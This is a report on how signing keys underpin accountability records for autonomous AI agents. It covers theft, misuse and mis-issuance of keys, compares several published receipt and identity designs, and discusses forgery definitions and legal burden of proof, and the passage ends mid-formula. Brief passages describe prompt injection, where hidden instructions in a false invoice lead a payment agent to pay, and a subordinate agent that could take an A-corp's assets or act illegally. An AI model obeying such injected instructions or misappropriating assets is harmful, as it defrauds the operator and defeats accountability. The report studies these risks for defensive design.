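# Operator and auditor key security in accountability schemes for autonomous agents

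## What signing keys do in holding an agent's operator to account

An autonomous AI agent is a program that carries out tasks, such as paying bills or changing software, with little step-by-step direction from a person. The person or organisation that runs the agent is its operator, and the operator should answer for what the agent does. That requires a way to show afterwards whose agent acted. Names are little help, because a program can give any name, and an agent may start many short-lived copies that are gone by the time anyone investigates. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call tying every AI action to a human principal "thin" identification, and propose doing it with cryptographic keys. In their scheme, agents act through a registered legal entity, and each action carries a signature that leads back to that entity's master key. An investigator can then follow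 the signatures to a human owner, and the law can assign responsibility by "key possession and delegation".

Holding an operator to account through signatures depends heavily on who possesses the signing key. The key is a secret number. An outsider can copy it, a badly written program can use it to sign the wrong document, and a certifier can attach the wrong name to it. How much are signed records of an agent's actions worth after such a failure, and how far can better key handling limit the damage? These questions apply both to the operator's key and to the keys of auditors, the outside parties that sign statements about an agent.

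Standards bodies are still collecting opinions. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a possible project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to apply existing identity standards to agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would look at ways to trace an action to the agent's identity and then to the human authority that delegated the permissions. In its call for comments, NIST (2026) asked about auditing and about non-repudiation, the property that a signer cannot credibly deny having signed. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* lists how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys among the open questions.

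### From a payment to a signed record

Suppose a furniture maker runs an agent that pays its suppliers. On 3 March the agent pays a timber merchant's invoice for $4,000. The furniture maker's system writes a short record of the payment, with the amount, payee, time and company's name, and signs it. A receipt is a signed record of one agent action or of one permission given to an agent. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), a working draft for an internet standard, defines a similar spending receipt but omits the company's name for privacy.

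The signature comes from a key pair, two mathematically related numbers. The owner keeps one of them secret; this is the signing key, which most standards call the private key. The other is the public key, which anyone may have, and nobody can feasibly work out the signing key from it. In most signature algorithms the software first computes a hash of the receipt, a short digest of fixed length. With a good hash function nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that give the same digest. The software then combines the hash with the signing key to produce the signature. If m is the receipt, H the hash function, sk the signing key, pk the public key and σ the signature, then

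σ = Sign(sk, H(m)), and Verify(pk, H(m), σ) returns either "valid" or "invalid".

If someone changes $4,000 to $400 in a signed receipt, the hash changes and the signature check fails. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly create a valid signature for a new receipt. Both protections depend on the signer keeping the private key secret, according to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023). Many companies therefore keep it in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that holds a key and signs on request without releasing it.

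The arithmetic shows that somebody with the use of sk signed m, but not who. A certificate links the key to a name. It is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party, issued by a certificate authority (CA). Before signing, the CA or a registration office working with it checks the applicant's identity documents, and strong algorithms do not make up for a careless check. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025) lists the strength of those documents and the trust that people can place in the CA among the things on which the security of the whole arrangement depends.

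A receipt in the furniture maker's own files would not satisfy a sceptic, because the furniture maker can delete it. Including a hash of the previous receipt in each new one helps only in part. As Farley points out, a gap in the middle of the chain is detectable, but deleting receipts from the end leaves every remaining link and signature valid, and the latest receipt is usually the one an operator would most want to delete. So the furniture maker sends its receipt to an outside auditor that keeps a transparency log, a public append-only record in which others can detect deletion or alteration. The auditor signs the state of the log with its own key.

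The log also signs a timestamp, a statement that the receipt existed at a given time. This timestamp is more reliable than the date inside the receipt, because the signer can write any date there. Farley reports a trial of this kind with Rekor, a public log from the open-source project Sigstore, and gives operators' backdating of receipts as the reason for it.

Keys also have to be rotated, meaning replaced with new ones, on a schedule or after an incident. Revoking a key or certificate means publishing a notice that nobody should trust it any longer. The notice can set a revocation date earlier than its own, and verifiers then reject signatures made from that earlier date onward.

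### What the later check relies on

In September the furniture maker and the merchant disagree about the invoice, and an outside accountant examines the record in four steps. Each step depends on someone having kept control of a key.

1. Check the CA's signature on the furniture maker's certificate. This relies on the CA alone having the use of the CA's key, and on the CA having identified its customer properly.
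2. Check whether the CA has revoked the certificate. The CA normally signs its revocation lists too, so this step also relies on the CA's control of its keys.
3. Check the signature on the receipt with the public key in the certificate. This relies on the furniture maker alone having the use of its signing key, on 3 March and on every day since, unless something else fixes the date of the receipt.
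4. Check the auditor's signature on the log, and confirm that the log holds this receipt with a log time of 3 March. This relies on the auditor's control of the auditor's key.

The accountant must also get the first public keys from somewhere other than the record being examined, because anyone can generate a key pair, sign a false receipt and enclose the matching public key. Farley calls a signature that verifies under such a key worse than no signature, because it gives false assurance.

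If all four steps pass, the accountant knows that someone with the use of the furniture maker's key signed this receipt no later than 3 March. But the contents are still the furniture maker's own account of events. If its system had signed the receipt before the transfer, the receipt would show that the company allowed the payment, but not whether the bank made it. A passing check also doesn't settle a lawsuit. Barker and Barker warn that non-repudiation in key management is not the same as non-repudiation in law, which involves other elements. They define accountability as the property that lets others trace an entity's actions "uniquely" to it. The word "uniquely" matters most, because when several parties can use a key, its signature doesn't show which of them signed. If every employee and every agent at the furniture maker shares one key, the receipt can be traced to the company but not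 to a particular employee or agent.

### Theft, misuse and mis-issuance

In key theft, an outsider obtains a copy of the signing key. Suppose an intruder copies the furniture maker's key on 17 March. The original stays in place and still works, so nothing looks wrong. The intruder can now sign a receipt for a $40,000 payment that the agent never made, date it 1 March, and it will pass the signature check in step 3. Barker and Barker treat everything a disclosed key has signed as suspect, which here includes the genuine receipt of 3 March, because no one can tell from a signature whether the owner or the thief made it.

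After the key is stolen, the older receipt can be trusted only if evidence independent of the key shows that it predates the theft. Barker and Barker describe a nearly identical case, in which a message that arrived on day 1 may still deserve confidence after a key compromise on day 15 if the recipient had it before day 15. In the invoice example, the log time provides this evidence. The true receipt entered the log on 3 March, and the forgery cannot have entered it before 17 March, whatever date it bears. The receipt is then only as trustworthy as the log. This approach also depends on somebody noticing the theft and dating it correctly, and Barker and Barker consider an undetected compromise the worst kind.

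Key misuse is different because the key stays in place but signs something its owner did not intend, or should not have signed. Suppose a fraudster sends the agent a false invoice with instructions hidden in the text. This is called prompt injection, and NIST asked about it in the same call for comments. The agent pays, and the furniture maker's system signs a receipt as usual. All four steps correctly pass, because the company's own key signed on the stated day and the log received the receipt on time. An HSM does not prevent this, because it signs what an authorised program submits. Log time does not help either, and rotation would give the same vulnerable agent a new key. A dishonest employee could produce the same result on purpose, and so could the furniture maker itself, by signing a receipt for a payment it never made. The record correctly identifies the key but does not show whether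 anyone at the company wanted the payment. Whether that excuses the operator depends on law or contract.

Mis-issuance occurs when a certifier vouches for a key that does not belong to the named party. An impostor generates a key pair, convinces the certifier that it is the furniture maker, and receives a certificate in that name. The impostor's false receipts then pass steps 1 to 3, even though the real company's key is safe, and the company may not know that a second certificate exists. According to NIST's signature standard, if nobody establishes who owns a key pair, forging a signature only requires falsely claiming an identity, so anyone with a working key pair can sign as the President of the United States.

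The same standard describes a less obvious version, in which a CA does not make applicants prove that they hold the signing key. A fraudster can then get a certificate that attaches its own name to somebody else's public key. It could present the receipt of 3 March as its own and ask the timber merchant for a refund. In both versions the true receipt is intact, but the accountant may find two certificates that contradict each other. The CA has to find the false certificate and revoke it, as giving the furniture maker a new key would not help.

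### Why an auditor's key endangers more records

The furniture maker is the operator, and a signature made with its key links it to a payment. The certificate authority (CA) and the log keeper are auditors, and signatures made with their keys give a stranger reason to believe the record of who acted and when.

If the furniture maker loses control of its key, its receipts come into doubt. A thief who copies the log keeper's key can sign a second version of the log, with a receipt missing or a log time changed, and show it to anyone they choose. If the log holds receipts from 400 operators, the accountant can no longer rely on a log time alone for any of them, even those whose own keys are safe. Comparing copies can still expose the false version, but only if someone saved earlier signed states of the log. A stolen CA key can also affect many operators. Barker and Barker note that its holder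 can create both fraudulent certificates and fraudulent revocation lists. Steps 1 and 2 therefore fail together. Recovery is also slow, because when a root CA loses its key, every party that relies on it must obtain and install a new trusted certificate, typically by expensive physical procedures.

Barker and Barker advise designing systems so that the compromise of one key exposes as little data as possible. An operator can largely follow this advice, for instance by giving each agent its own key. An auditor can follow it only in part, because the auditor's value comes from many strangers relying on the same few keys.

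The two losses also compound. After the theft of 17 March, the receipt of 3 March could still be trusted because of the log. If the log keeper's key has leaked too, nothing in the signed record can distinguish the true receipt from a forgery. An operator that secretly controls both keys can forge records from the start. This is why Farley accepts a second signature as independent corroboration only when the verifier has grounds, from outside the receipt, to believe that the receipt signer does not control the second key.

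### Why the evidence comes from software and cryptocurrency

Signed agent receipts are too new to have much of a track record. Farley's draft dates from August 2026, and eight of the eleven implementations it describes come from Farley's own organisation. Most of the evidence on what happens to keys under attack comes from two older uses of signatures, code signing and cryptocurrency bridges. In code signing, a software publisher signs its programs so that computers can check where they came from before installing them. A cryptocurrency bridge is a service that takes in assets on one blockchain and releases matching assets on another once enough of its keyholders have signed. Both have depended on signing keys for years, and attackers have good reason to want those keys, because a publisher's key makes malicious software look legitimate and a bridge's keys release money directly.

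Experience from older fields such as blockchain bridges and software publishing should be a fair guide to how organisations lose keys and how quickly they replace them, but a weaker guide to who wins an argument about an old receipt. A bridge theft shows on a public ledger as missing funds. A forged receipt removes no funds by itself and may go unread until a dispute months later, so undetected compromise is probably a bigger worry for agents than it has been for bridges. A software publisher also seldom gains by disowning its own signature, whereas an operator facing a claim for damages has a strong motive to say that somebody stole the key.

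## What published agent accountability designs assume about their keys

In the invoice example, the furniture maker signs the receipt for its own agent's payment. Alternatively, the person who gave the agent its permissions could sign before the payment, or the bank could sign after making it. Published designs include all three arrangements, and in each, the record depends on a different party's key.

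Three of the designs are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. All three are proposals by individuals, not standards. An Internet-Draft expires after six months at most, and its author can change the rules on keys in any revision. Farley, for example, banned the use of public keys enclosed in a receipt only in revision 02, after a public stress test of revision 01 exposed the gap.

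### Keys on the operator's side

Farley's format, Acta, leaves signing to whoever runs a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the tools it calls. The proxy intercepts a call, checks it against a policy, and signs a receipt that gives the tool's name, the time and the decision, which can be to allow the call, deny it, slow it down or hold it for human approval. In the furniture maker's case, the proxy would run on the company's own computers, and the company would hold the key.

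An "allow" receipt, in Farley's words, "records permission, not performance", so an Acta signature shows only that the holder of the key issued the decision. The receipt can also include a hash of the policy. If the operator publishes its policy files, anyone can recompute the hash and see which rules the operator claims to have applied, but they must still trust the operator that the proxy applied them.

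According to the draft, if someone compromises the key, "all receipts signed with that key become suspect". Farley's remedy is rotation, in which the issuer publishes a new key and the dates each key starts and stops being valid. Verifiers should check those dates when they are available. The draft has no revocation notice for keys and no rule for separating old genuine receipts from forgeries. Validity dates alone don't help much, because a thief can backdate a receipt to when the stolen key was valid, and the outside log that would expose this is optional in Acta.

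The operator's website is a second weak point. Farley recommends that issuers publish their public keys there, in a file at a fixed address. An intruder who took over the site could replace the public key with their own, without access to the signing key, and receipts signed by the intruder would then verify.

Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, proposes a similar format and states its limits more openly. The signer is again a control program next to the agent, not the agent itself. An attacker who copies the key or can run code with the signer's privileges can write a log of events that never happened or re-sign an altered history from any point onward. "Nothing in this document detects that," Sahu writes. The draft deliberately does not require an outside log, because some of its intended users work on networks with no connection to one.

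In the furniture maker's case, an intruder who copied the key on 17 March could rewrite even the genuine receipt of 3 March. Only someone who had kept an earlier copy of the log could show that the receipt had been changed.

Keeping the key in a separate program protects the record from the agent. If a fraudster manipulates the agent with a false invoice but does not get into the proxy, the proxy still records the call the agent made. The separation does not protect the record from the company that runs both programs, or from an intruder who controls that company's computers.

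*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) compares seven other receipt projects, including Acta. In six of them, the signing key is held by the agent, its platform or other equipment the operator controls. In the seventh, an open-source project called Signet, the server that receives a call also signs its response with its own key.

### A permission that the user signs first

*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) distinguishes the user, whose money or data the agent handles, from the operator, who builds and runs the agent. The furniture maker has so far been both. If it hires a software company to run its payment agent, the furniture maker remains the user and the software company becomes the operator.

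Before the agent starts, the software company shows the furniture maker its instructions and the permissions it wants. The furniture maker then signs a receipt that lists what the agent may do and must never do, when the permission starts and ends, and a hash of the instructions. A public log timestamps the receipt, and the agent may not act until the log has confirmed it. If the software company later changes its instructions, the hash no longer matches and the agent must refuse to act.

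In principle, neither the software company nor an intruder in its systems can fake the customer's consent without the customer's key. But the receipt covers only what the agent was allowed to do. Separate log entries cover what it did, and the agent signs those with its own key, which is kept in software that the operator runs. The permission checks run in that software too. Nelson acknowledges that a compromised agent program could request a check and ignore the answer. To prevent this, Nelson proposes protected hardware and controls in the operating system, though the prototype only simulates the hardware.

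An attacker who steals the user's key "can issue Delegation Receipts in the User's name". Nelson addresses the aftermath in three passages that are hard to reconcile.

- The threat model tells the user to sign each revocation with the same private key that signed the receipt. This works if the thief only made a copy. A user who has lost the key altogether cannot sign anything, and a thief can use the same rule to cancel genuine permissions and stop the agent.
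- A section on authority also lets the operator revoke receipts issued under its instructions, along with a platform authority if the operator has designated one. That helps a user without a key, but it means that the user depends on the operator again.
- A section on lost and stolen keys tells the user to revoke every active receipt made with the key, and only then to start using a new one.

All of these steps cancel receipts, not the key. After the furniture maker revokes its old permissions, the thief can sign a new one, which will not be on the list of revoked receipts. Nelson advises users to warn operators about a compromise and to log key changes, but the verification algorithm has no step that rejects a compromised key.

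A more basic gap is that the algorithm checks the signature with the public key in the receipt itself, a practice Farley bans. Nelson requires the signature to come from the user's key, but none of the algorithm's fifteen checks establishes whose key it is. A verifier who followed only those checks would accept a permission that the software company had signed with a key pair it had just generated.

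Nelson recommends that users rotate keys at least every 90 days and that revocations reach active verifiers within 60 seconds. By default, a verifier may rely on revocation data up to an hour old, and a verifier working offline skips the revocation check unless the receipt forbids skipping it. Actions taken before the log timestamps a revocation remain valid. If an intruder copied the furniture maker's key on 17 March and the company revoked the forged permission on 2 April, sixteen days of payments would count as authorised.

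### A receipt from the party that received the call

Figuera argues that neither an agent nor its operator should write the only record of what the agent did. *Notarized Agents* describes Sello, a protocol in which the service that receives the agent's call signs the receipt. For the 3 March payment, that service is the furniture maker's bank.

The agent carries an authorisation token, a signed file it presents to services to show it has permission. The token includes a public encryption key belonging to the agent's owner, here the furniture maker. Anyone can encrypt a message with that key, but only the furniture maker can decrypt it. The issuer's signature on the token stops the agent from swapping in a different key.

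1. The bank checks the issuer's signature on the token.
2. The bank makes the payment, or refuses it.
3. The bank writes a short record with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the response.
4. The bank encrypts the record with the furniture maker's key from the token.
5. The bank signs the encrypted record with its own signing key.
6. The bank sends the signed receipt to a public log, normally one that the token names.
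7. The log returns a proof that it contains the receipt.

In the notation used earlier, with Enc for encryption,

receipt = Sign(sk_bank, Enc(pk_owner, record)).

To reconstruct what its agent did, the furniture maker computes a hash of the token and searches the log for receipts that contain that hash. For each receipt, it checks the log's proof, looks up the bank's public key in a registry, verifies the bank's signature and decrypts the record.

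The agent never holds the bank's key, so a hijacked agent cannot forge a receipt for a payment. It also cannot stop the bank from publishing receipts for real payments. Because the bank signs after it acts, its receipt records the outcome, which an Acta decision receipt does not.

Computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle. On a laptop, Figuera measured a median of about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to check one. The test used a simulated log on the same machine, so these times exclude sending receipts over a network.

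Figuera describes larger problems with the protocol, including suppression. If the agent acts where no participating service can detect it, there is no receipt, and an owner looking at an empty log cannot tell whether the agent was idle or active elsewhere. Figuera suggests that certain services could publish regular "heartbeat" receipts, so that a gap would be a warning, but concedes that the operator could block those too.

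Services can also collude with the operator. A dishonest bank can sign a receipt for a payment that never happened, and the receipt alone would not show that it is false. Figuera assumes that at least one service the agent calls is honest, and relies on comparing receipts from different services. If a timber purchase involved a bank, a merchant and a haulier, a false receipt from the bank would have no matching receipts from the other two. This comparison is impossible if only one service is involved, as may happen in a simple bank transfer.

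Retrieval can be incomplete even when every service is honest. A log keeper who holds twenty matching receipts can return only ten, and all ten will pass every check. Omissions can also be accidental, because Rekor, Sello's reference log, does not necessarily index the field that owners need to search. To guard against omissions, an owner could download the whole log, use several logs, or ask the log keeper to sign a statement that the results are complete. The first version of Sello guarantees none of these measures, so an accountant could rely on the receipts retrieved but could not conclude that there were no others.

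The last problem is that nobody uses Sello. "In 2026, that adoption is zero," Figuera writes, because services have no reason to issue receipts. Regulators could require receipts, payment systems could make them a condition of settlement, or customers could pay more to services that provide them. Until services start issuing them, nobody can observe how Sello's keys hold up in practice.

For the main security argument, Figuera assumes that the attacker has neither the services' signing keys nor the owner's decryption key. Figuera separately considers the theft of a service's signing key, which would let the thief sign false receipts in the service's name for any customer whose encryption key the thief knows. As a remedy, a registry lists each revoked key with a date, and owners reject receipts signed with that key if their log time is on or after that date. Owners may use a copy of the registry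 up to 24 hours old, so a revocation can take a day to reach them.

Figuera's list of keys that the attacker lacks omits two that also matter. Whoever controls the registry's signing key could attach a false public key to the bank's name, which is mis-issuance. Figuera describes the registry as a placeholder that a production system would have to replace. Whoever controls the token issuer's key could create a token with a different encryption key in it. The furniture maker could not then find the resulting receipts, because it would not have the token to search with, and it could not read them even if it found them.

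Losing a key has different effects from having it stolen. If the furniture maker loses its decryption key, nobody can forge anything as a result, but all its past receipts become permanently unreadable.

### What identity schemes take for granted

A receipt names an agent or a company, and somebody has to establish what that name refers to. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026), each organisation runs its own certificate authority for its agents. Partner organisations exchange the public keys of these authorities directly, with no shared authority above them. An agent signs each request with its own key, and the receiving organisation checks the signature and certificate before allowing the request. The receiving organisation then records each permitted action in its own signed log.

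When the furniture maker's agent calls the bank, the bank therefore keeps and signs the record, much as in Sello. When the agent changes something inside the furniture maker's own systems, the furniture maker signs the record with its CA key, which also certifies its agents. A thief with that key could certify a false agent and write a log of what that agent did. Nguyen and Husain say that an agent cannot deny a logged action "as long as the organization's signing key was not stolen", and that a thief could build a complete alternative history that would pass verification.

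The scheme limits the damage from a stolen key because an organisation's CA can vouch only for that organisation's own agents. A thief with the furniture maker's key could not certify an agent as the bank's. Nguyen and Husain tested this rule in a simulation by having one organisation's CA vouch for another organisation. Without defences, the AI models themselves refused 75% of the attempts, and with the rule in place the system stopped all of them.

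Nguyen and Husain left out key rotation and other key management "since no attack in our threat model ...". The threat model does include stolen certificates, but a certificate is useless to a thief who lacks the matching private key. In the test of that attack, an impostor presented a certificate from an authority that the federation did not recognise. Across fourteen kinds of attack, the full set of defences raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%, but none of the fourteen involved an outsider using a copy of an agent's key. The revocation tests covered only the removal of an entire partner organisation, and nobody measured how long recovery from a stolen key would take.

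Rotation would also be awkward to add. An agent's identifier in this scheme is a hash of its public key, so a new key gives the agent a new identifier. An investigator would need a separate, trustworthy record that the two identifiers belonged to the same agent.

In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) likewise derive an agent's identifier from its public key and record it on a blockchain. Their ABCD framework has four layers: algorithmic (the agent's model and configuration), behavioural (its measured conduct), cryptographic (its keys) and delegation (its permissions from a human owner). The owner signs a credential that gives the agent a particular permission for a fixed period.

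The framework comes with a proof that impersonation is infeasible. If an adversary A does not have the private key sk_X of agent X, then

Pr[a verifier accepts A as X] ≤ ε, where ε is negligibly small.

The theorem does not cover a thief who has sk_X, though the behavioural layer might catch one. In a worked example from Ramil and colleagues, an alarm goes off when an agent that normally responds in 200 milliseconds takes 280, because the difference of 80 exceeds the tolerance of 45. But they also have the agent sign its own performance figures with its private key, so a thief could send normal figures to a verifier who relied on them.

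The owner can revoke an agent's permissions early, which is the framework's most useful defence against a stolen agent key. In the same example, trades above $10,000 have to wait 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes. Smaller trades have no waiting period. A revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final, so one submitted five blocks into the wait is final at block 25, in time to stop a $50,000 trade, while one submitted at block 50 is final at block 70, which is too late. On these figures, the owner has roughly nine minutes to notice the theft and revoke the agent's permissions.

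Ramil and colleagues' framework has no procedure for replacing the owner's own key. They argue that an owner who signed a link to an agent cannot later deny it, but a thief with the owner's key could sign a link to an agent the owner had never seen.

In Arbel and colleagues' proposal, possession of a key has legal force. They propose a registered entity, called an A-corp, that can own property, make contracts and be sued. AI agents manage it on behalf of human owners. The owners give a digital certificate to a top-level AI manager, which can pass limited permissions to other agents. An action legally counts as the A-corp's own only if it carries the certificate.

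This rule is clear, but it makes losing the certificate very dangerous, since whoever holds it can sell the A-corp's assets. Arbel and colleagues expect this danger to make managers careful, because a badly chosen subordinate could take the assets or "engage in illegal activity for which the A-corp would be blamed". Managers should have the same motive to guard against outside thieves, but that does not settle who bears the loss when precautions fail. If using the certificate were enough to make an action the A-corp's, a thief's contracts would bind the A-corp. The human owners might fare better, because Arbel and colleagues would hold them responsible where they could reasonably have averted the harm. A court could then consider how well they had protected the certificate.

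### Where the dependence ends up

| Design | Signer | Independent of the operator? | Revocation rule | Key theft in the threat model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acta, Farley | Whoever runs the proxy | No, if the operator runs it | Validity dates for keys, no revocation notice | Yes, in brief: all receipts become suspect |
| Hash-chained receipts, Sahu | Control program beside the agent | No | None | Yes, as something the format cannot detect |
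| Delegation receipts, Nelson | User signs permissions, agent signs actions | Permissions yes, actions no | User, operator or platform authority cancels receipts | Yes, but the remedy leaves the key usable |
| Sello, Figuera | Service that receives the call | Yes, unless the two collude | Registry of revoked keys, applied by log time | Outside the main assumptions, with a separate analysis for service keys |
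| Agent Trust Infrastructure, Nguyen and Husain | Agent signs requests, each organisation's CA signs certificates and log | Only for calls to another organisation | Each organisation keeps its own list | Stolen certificates yes, stolen keys only as a limitation |
| ABCD, Ramil and colleagues | Agent, and owner for permissions | No | Owner cancels permissions on a blockchain | No, the proof assumes the attacker lacks the key |
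| A-corp, Arbel and colleagues | AI agent with the A-corp's certificate | No | Managers limit and review permissions | Covers misuse by a badly chosen agent |

Of these designs, only Sello takes the operator's signing key out of the record of actions altogether. Agent Trust Infrastructure does so only for calls between organisations, and the Delegation Receipt Protocol would do so for permissions if verifiers had a reliable source for users' public keys. In the other four, a single key on the operator's or owner's side is still enough to falsify the record.

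Designs that remove the operator's key rely on another party's key instead, and the risks depend on whose key it is. Theft of a user's key endangers only that user's permissions, but a small business may not protect its key well. A bank probably protects its keys better, but a thief who stole one could forge receipts about many customers. The risk is greater still with Sello's registry key, because it is used to certify every service on the list. In these designs, the bank and the registry keeper become auditors in the sense used earlier.

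If two designs were combined so that the furniture maker signed the permission and the bank signed the payment, a forger would need both keys to fake a complete and consistent record. An operator facing a claim would also find it harder to blame a stolen signing key, since its own key would have signed neither document. It could still say that somebody had stolen the agent's token, because a Sello receipt identifies the token presented, and anyone with a copy could have presented it.

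## What a signature proves once its key may have been stolen

An operator accused of a bad payment can always claim that someone stole its key. The signature on the receipt cannot show whether this is true, because cryptographers define a secure signature as one that is infeasible to forge without the key.

### What counts as a forgery

Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, complained that people had called signature schemes "secure" without specifying against what kind of attack. Their definition, which is still the standard one, assumes an attacker that knows the public key and can get the real signer to sign any messages it likes, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures. Their example is a notary, who has to sign more or less whatever documents people bring. A program that signs receipts for an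 agent is in much the same position, since anyone who sends the agent an invoice influences what the next receipt will contain.

The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on even one message that the signer never signed, including a meaningless one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this existential forgery. It is the mildest of the four kinds of break they list, and the worst is working out the signing key itself. A scheme that withstands the mildest break under the strongest attack therefore withstands the others too. If m₁, …, m_q are the messages the signer signed at the attacker's request, and the attacker then offers a new message m* with signature σ*, the requirement is

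Pr[Verify(pk, H(m*), σ*) = "valid" and m* ∉ {m₁, …, m_q}] ≤ ε

for every attacker with a feasible amount of computing time, where ε is negligibly small. *Proof-of-forgery for hash-based signatures* (2019) also describes a stricter property, strong unforgeability, under which the attacker cannot even make a second signature on a message the signer has already signed. Without it, a bookkeeper who counted signatures instead of payments might count one payment twice.

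We can conclude from the definition that whoever made a valid signature had the use of sk. The formula includes a public key but no person, so the certificate is still needed to link that key to the furniture maker. The definition also assumes that the attacker lacks sk, so a scheme still counts as secure in the technical sense even though a thief who has sk can always produce a valid signature on any message.

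The definition of forgery also excludes key misuse. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that getting a real signature from the signer is not forgery, any more than passing around an authentic handwritten signature is. If a fraudster's hidden instructions lead an agent to pay and its control program to sign, the fraudster has not committed forgery under this definition.

### The mathematical assumption

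Security proofs for signatures are usually conditional. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that forging signatures in their scheme is as hard as factoring large numbers, so anyone who found a fast way to factor could forge them. Some older schemes could be forged without stealing a key. John Pollard found a way to forge a signature on any chosen message in one scheme from 1984, using only the public key and without learning the secret one.

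This assumption is now in some doubt for part of the cryptography in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

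The statement does not say whether the affected algorithms include any signature algorithm. If one were affected, and the weakness allowed forgery, it would be as if every key of that type had been stolen at once. There would be no intrusion to detect and no date of theft from which to revoke. Replacing a key with another of the same type would not help, so operators would have to change the algorithm. They would also need to protect old receipts, for example by having a log timestamp them again under a post-quantum algorithm before anyone can forge the old signatures.

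New signature algorithms can have weaknesses. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production systems. For receipts signed today, key theft is still the more practical worry because it works against every algorithm.

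### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose the accountant has a receipt for a $40,000 payment with a valid signature, and the furniture maker says that a thief made it. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence changes the odds between two explanations by the ratio of how probable each makes that evidence:

odds after = odds before × Pr(valid signature | owner signed) / Pr(valid signature | thief signed).

Both probabilities are 1, so the odds don't change. Only other evidence can change them, such as traces of an intrusion, the bank's own records or the account where the money ended up.

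If the accountant accepts a receipt that a thief signed with the operator's key, it wrongly attributes the thief's act to the operator, but if it rejects a genuine receipt, the operator can disown its own act by claiming the key was stolen.

Itkis and Reyzin observe in *Forward-Secure Signatures with Optimal Signing and Verifying* that one of the easiest ways for a signer to disown a signature is to post the secret key anonymously on the internet and claim to be the victim of a break-in. Strangers then do have the key, and the signer is lying only about how they got it. Revoking the key does not help people who accepted its earlier signatures, whom Itkis and Reyzin describe as "at the mercy of the signer". An honest signer would sign the old documents again with a new key, but a dishonest one could leave out any that had become inconvenient.

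A stricter standard for believing allegations of key theft excuses fewer operators who lie but blames more whose keys were stolen, and a looser standard does the reverse. To reduce both errors, the accountant needs evidence that neither the thief nor the operator could have made up.

### Who has to prove the theft

When the evidence is evenly balanced, the burden of proof decides which error a court risks. The main American rule is in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. Section 9 attributes an electronic signature to a person "if it was the act of the person". A party can prove this in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure worked. The Act creates no presumption that a valid signature came from the key's owner, so the party relying on the signature ordinarily has to persuade the court. The furniture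 maker would only have to leave the court unconvinced that the signature was its own act, which it could do without proving a theft.

Under the Act, an operator has a much weaker defence if it blames its agent than if it blames a thief. Section 14 allows software agents to form contracts even if no person reviewed their actions, and the drafters' comments treat such an agent as a tool of the person using it.

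The European Union's eIDAS regulation, adopted in 2014, sets different rules for different grades of signature. The highest grade, called qualified, requires a certificate from a supervised provider and a certified device to hold the key. A qualified signature by an individual has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. Companies use electronic seals instead, and courts must presume that data under a qualified seal is intact and that its stated origin is correct. A company that used a qualified seal and later claimed that its key had been stolen would have to bring evidence against that presumption. German procedural law has a similar rule for qualified signatures, under which only facts that raise serious doubt can overturn the appearance of authenticity.

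Lower grades carry no such presumption, although a court cannot refuse them as evidence merely because they are electronic or unqualified. A key that an operator generates itself and publishes on its own website, as Farley recommends, would not be qualified. A party relying on a receipt signed with such a key would be in roughly the same position in a European dispute as in an American one.

eIDAS also determines who bears the burden of proof when someone claims damages from an auditor that provides certificates or timestamps. The claimant has to prove that a non-qualified provider acted intentionally or negligently, whereas a qualified provider has to prove that it did not. A qualified log keeper or certifier that lost its key would therefore have to show that it had taken proper care.

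These rules fit poorly with how cryptographers talk about non-repudiation. *Digital signatures with Quantum Candies* (2021), for example, treats it as a property that a signature scheme can guarantee. Adrian McCullagh and William Caelli objected to such language in *Non-Repudiation in the Digital Environment* (2000). The law has long let people challenge a signature as a forgery, or as genuine but obtained by fraud or undue influence. They argued that the technical usage either takes away that right or moves the burden of proof from the recipient to the supposed signer.

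The objection seems right for most agent receipts. Itkis and Reyzin, themselves cryptographers, accept that a leaked key undermines non-repudiation. When a signer does face a heavier burden of proof, as with a qualified seal, that burden comes from legislation that also regulates the certificate and the device, and the signature algorithm alone could not justify it.

### Why a thief can choose the date

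A signature does not show when it was made, and anyone who holds the key can write any date in the receipt. The intruder of 17 March could therefore date a forgery 1 March, so a key theft casts doubt on receipts dated before it as well as after it.

The oldest widely used remedy is a trusted timestamp. A software publisher sends its signature to a timestamping authority, which adds the current time and signs the two together. Kotzias, Matic and colleagues, in *Certified PUP*, a 2015 study of code signing on Windows, tested how these timestamps interact with revocation. If a publisher had a program timestamped at time t_ts, and the certificate's revocation date was t_rev, Windows went on accepting the program whenever

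t_ts < t_rev.

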